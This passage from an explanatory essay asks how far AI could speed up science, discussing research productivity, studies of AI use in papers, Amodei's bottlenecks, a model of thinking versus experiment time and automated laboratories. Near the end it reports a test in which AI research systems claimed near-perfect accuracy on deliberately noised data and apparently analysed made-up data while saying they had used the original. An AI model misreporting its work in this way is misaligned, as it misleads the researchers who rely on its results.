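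The result depends on how one counts ideas. Doubling the transistor count of the first microprocessor, from 1971, meant adding about 2,300 transistors, while doubling that of a chip with 20 billion means adding 20 billion. Each researcher now achieves far more if we count transistors added. Percentages are the natural measure for economists explaining growth, but it is less clear that they measure how hard discoveries are to make.

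Bloom and colleagues estimated the "effective number of researchers" by dividing spending on research by the wages of skilled workers, so the figure is not a count of people. If a skilled worker earned $200,000 a year, a laboratory's purchase of $100 million of equipment would raise the estimate as much as employing 500 more people for a year. The decline in research productivity could therefore mean that researchers are struggling with harder problems or that experiments need more expensive machines.

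*Against the burden of knowledge* offers other possible explanations by comparing science to a car that burns more fuel without going any faster. The car may be climbing a hill, or its engine may be wasting fuel. Similarly, ideas may face more barriers before anyone can turn them into products, or scientific institutions may waste the money they receive. A superintelligence would help most if the problem is too little insight, and much less if it is the price of a machine or the wait for a building to be approved.

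### What scientists have produced with AI

Researchers now use AI widely enough that its effects on science as a whole can be studied. Jedlička cites a Stanford report that counted about 80,000 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, over a quarter more than in 2024. The largest study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model used the titles and abstracts to identify 310,957 papers (0.75 percent) whose researchers had used AI. Its choices agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

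| | With AI, compared with without |
|---|---|
| Papers per scientist per year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per scientist per year | 4.84 times as many |
| Time for a junior scientist to become a project leader | 7.33 years instead of 8.70 |
| Range of topics in a batch of papers | 4.63% smaller |
| How often papers that cite the same work also cite each other | 22% less |

To measure the range of topics, the researchers converted each paper into 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together, and calculated how widely a batch of papers was spread.

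These are comparisons, not experiments, and Hao and colleagues say that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. The productivity gap remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but a well-funded, ambitious scientist may be more likely both to try AI and to publish a lot. The definition of an AI user may also exaggerate the gap. Their analysis of careers counted anyone who had ever published an AI paper as an AI user. If AI papers were scattered at random, a scientist with 30 papers would have about a 20 percent chance of having at least one, and a scientist with three papers about 2 percent. If the publication figures use the same definition, AI users would look more productive even if AI had not helped them.

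The 4.63 percent narrowing is the difference between AI papers and other papers. Fewer than one in a hundred papers are AI papers, so they can't have narrowed science as a whole by anything like that much. The reason for the difference matters more here than its size. Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data explained where scientists used AI, and that funding and a topic's earlier impact did not. Most of the AI in the study was of older kinds, such as neural networks for classifying images, and the evidence on large language models is preliminary.

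A superintelligence would also find more to do where data are plentiful, even without the incentive of citations. It could learn more from scarce data than present tools can, within statistical limits. Hao and colleagues doubt the fourth condition. They point out that major discoveries have usually come from new ways of observing nature, and they want AI that extends scientists' ability to sense and experiment as well as to analyse existing data.

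A randomised study could separate cause from selection. In November 2024 a doctoral student at MIT posted a paper that appeared to be such a study, about the randomised introduction of an AI tool at a company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the paper claimed gains of 44 percent in new materials, 39 percent in patents and 17 percent in product innovations. It became well known before any journal had accepted it. In May 2025 MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* announced that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The paper's figures are worthless as evidence, but forecasts made before that announcement may still rely on them.

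### Amodei's limiting factors

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei asks how much good extra intelligence does when something else is in short supply. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his comparison with an air force, which gains nothing by hiring pilots if it has run out of planes. He names five things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI:

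- **The speed of the physical world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and an experiment on them has to wait.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose among them.
- **Inherent complexity.** In a chaotic system, tiny errors in the starting conditions soon ruin any forecast.
- **Human constraints.** Clinical trials need volunteers and approval, and people may refuse or change their habits slowly.
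- **Physical law.** No amount of intelligence will send a signal faster than light.

He expects AI to find ways around many of these in time, though not around physical law. For biology, he predicts at least ten times the present rate of discovery, so that the next 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten. He reasons that a few discoveries, many of them tools for measuring or altering cells, have driven much of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries far faster. He is very sceptical that AI could make a century of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

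Amodei's tenfold estimate assumes what he calls powerful AI. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his definition, which includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering, he describes this AI as "a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do" rather than a method of data analysis. This virtual biologist orders new experiments, so even if his prediction comes true, it will not show that pooled data were enough. The tenfold figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and he runs a company that sells AI.

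Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. A reply in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that nothing could speed up or get around most of his bottlenecks. Another reply, in a copy of the discussion, suggests that human-like robots alone could speed up real-life experiments at least tenfold, and that nanotechnology might do more. This is a fair objection to assuming that laboratories will stay as they are. But someone would have to build the robots first, and experiments on aging in mice would still have to wait for the mice to age.

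Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, thinks Amodei is too optimistic and expects a repeat of the productivity paradox. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, so the precedent suggests a delay and not necessarily a failure. Blekhman also quotes Hassabis's description of AlphaFold as a billion years of doctoral work done in one year, which is roughly five years for each of 200 million predicted structures. Biology didn't advance by a billion years, because researchers weren't waiting for most of those structures.

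### The argument that AI could slow science

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, go further and argue that AI may do harm, and that so far it has been "an unhealthy shock to science". The number of papers has grown exponentially while breakthroughs have not kept pace, which they call the production-progress paradox. Scientists advance their careers by publishing a lot, and AI makes publishing easier, so it could widen the gap. It also lets people use methods they don't understand well, which adds errors like those Kapoor and Narayanan found in their survey of leakage. They compare speeding up the production of research to "adding lanes to a highway when the slowdown is actually caused by a tollbooth", a line that Requarth quotes with approval in *AI won't fix a broken system*.

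The mass-produced papers from American health surveys support them, and so do the errors in papers written by AI agents. Their paradox is less certain, because any measure of progress faces the same difficulty as counting transistors. A comment reproduced in *How AI could slow scientific progress* calls the essay's framing misleading. One good reason to agree is that the essay opens with AI company leaders' predictions about much more powerful systems, while much of its evidence concerns how people use current ones. A superintelligence wouldn't face career pressure to publish, and it could check other people's papers as well as write its own.

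Experiments would still limit progress, however. If scientists spend years waiting for equipment, approval or patients, an AI that produces a thousand good hypotheses a day will mostly add to the backlog of untested ones. It could help by identifying which hypothesis to test first.

### How much time instant thinking saves

Suppose a research project takes ten years, half of it spent on thinking and half on experiments. If an AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the project still takes five years. Better thinking can also change the experiments, which this calculation leaves out. A more complete version is:

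total time = H / s + R × t

Here H is the time people would spend thinking, s is how many times faster the AI thinks, R is the number of rounds of experiments that must be done in sequence, and t is the time each round takes. However large s becomes, the total time can't fall below R × t.

For example, suppose one of 11 contaminants is making laboratory mice ill, and it takes six months of exposure to show whether a substance is harmful. Researchers who test one contaminant at a time may need ten experiments, or five years, to identify it (if the first ten are harmless, it must be the eleventh). An AI could instead give the mice a mixture of about half the suspects. If the mice fall ill, the harmful contaminant is in the mixture, and if they stay well, it is among the rest. Repeating this cuts the number of suspects from 11 to at most 6, then 3, then 2, then 1, so four experiments are always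 enough.

These four experiments can also run at the same time. The AI numbers the contaminants from 1 to 11 in four-digit binary, so number 5 is 0101. The first group of mice gets every contaminant with a 1 in the first position, the second group gets every one with a 1 in the second, and so on. If only the second and fourth groups fall ill, the harmful contaminant is number 5.

| Change to the project | Thinking | Experiments | Total |
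|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 10 rounds of 6 months | 10 years |
| Instant thinking | None | 10 rounds of 6 months | 5 years |
| Instant thinking and mixtures | None | 4 rounds of 6 months | 2 years |
| Instant thinking and mixtures tested at once | None | 1 round of 6 months | 6 months |

With room for enough mice, the researchers could also have tested ten contaminants separately at the same time, without any clever design, so money can replace some of the insight.

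Pooled data can narrow down the possible causes, but while more than one remains, the data are useful but not sufficient. If old toxicology records rule out all but two of the contaminants, a single experiment will identify the cause. If they rule out all but one, nobody needs to do an experiment, and the fourth condition holds for this question.

Real projects are rarely this simple. Two contaminants may be harmless separately but harmful together, in which case the binary code will give a wrong answer and the AI will need more experiments to discover the error. Unexpected results also add rounds, as when two ingredients in the Gemini and Molecule.one project reacted badly with each other. Some experiments also take much longer than others. Testing directly whether a drug taken at 50 prevents dementia at 70 takes twenty years. A blood test that predicted dementia could shorten the trial,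 but showing that the test works would require records of people followed for long enough. Those records may already exist, so an archive could save time here too.

Amodei's tenfold gain would require the ten-year project to finish in one year. Even if thinking took no time, the five years of experiments would have to go five times as fast. If experiments took up nine of the ten years, they would have to go nine times as fast. The gain therefore depends more on changing how scientists experiment than on thinking faster, although a clever AI might make that change.

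*Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production* models the bottleneck by multiplying the productivities of four stages of research. Its example is AlphaFold, which greatly speeds up one stage while slow tests and clinical trials limit the benefit. The example is good, but the formula doesn't fit it, because multiplying any one factor by a thousand multiplies the whole product by a thousand, however small the other factors are. A bottleneck appears when the times of the stages are added instead, since speeding up one stage doesn't shorten the others.

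### What automated laboratories can do

Automated laboratories can reduce both R and t. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes two early examples from King's own research. Adam, which studied the genes of yeast, stored competing hypotheses as logical statements and gave each a probability. It chose the experiments that would best distinguish between the hypotheses, carried them out with robots and updated the probabilities. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Its successor, Eve, searched for drugs, using the results of each set of tests to choose which compounds to test next.

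Eve's approach developed into the self-driving laboratory, which chooses, performs and analyses experiments within a domain that people have defined. By 2026 such laboratories were in use in chemistry, materials science and biology. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that researchers at the Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley national laboratories in the US had developed fully automated materials laboratories. A robot that never stops can work 168 hours a week, about four times as many as a person, and can handle hundreds of samples at once. Molecule.one's platform ran its thousands of reactions for OpenAI in two rounds.

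These are mostly experiments that finish quickly and fit on a small plate. Faster robots do little to speed up an experiment that consists mainly of waiting. King says machines can already automate the individual parts of science, but combining them is an unsolved problem. He thinks people are still better at the practical know-how of experiments and at recognising which questions are important. His list of weaknesses deserves some weight because he is an enthusiast who says progress towards automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 is ahead of schedule.

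The software that would direct the robots has not always been reliable either. Undark describes a test in which Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues added noise to a dataset so that perfect accuracy was impossible. An AI system from the company Sakana still reported accuracy of 95 and sometimes 100 percent. It and a second system sometimes seem to have analysed data they had made up and reported that they had used the original dataset. Newer systems may be more careful, and a superintelligence presumably would be. But a laboratory run by a system like the ones tested could waste months of robot time on a false result before anyone noticed.

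In medicine, the slowest experiments are on people. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded to develop drugs with AlphaFold's successors, had 17 candidate molecules under development in the autumn of 2026, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. Its software may have greatly shortened the search for those molecules, but it can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years.
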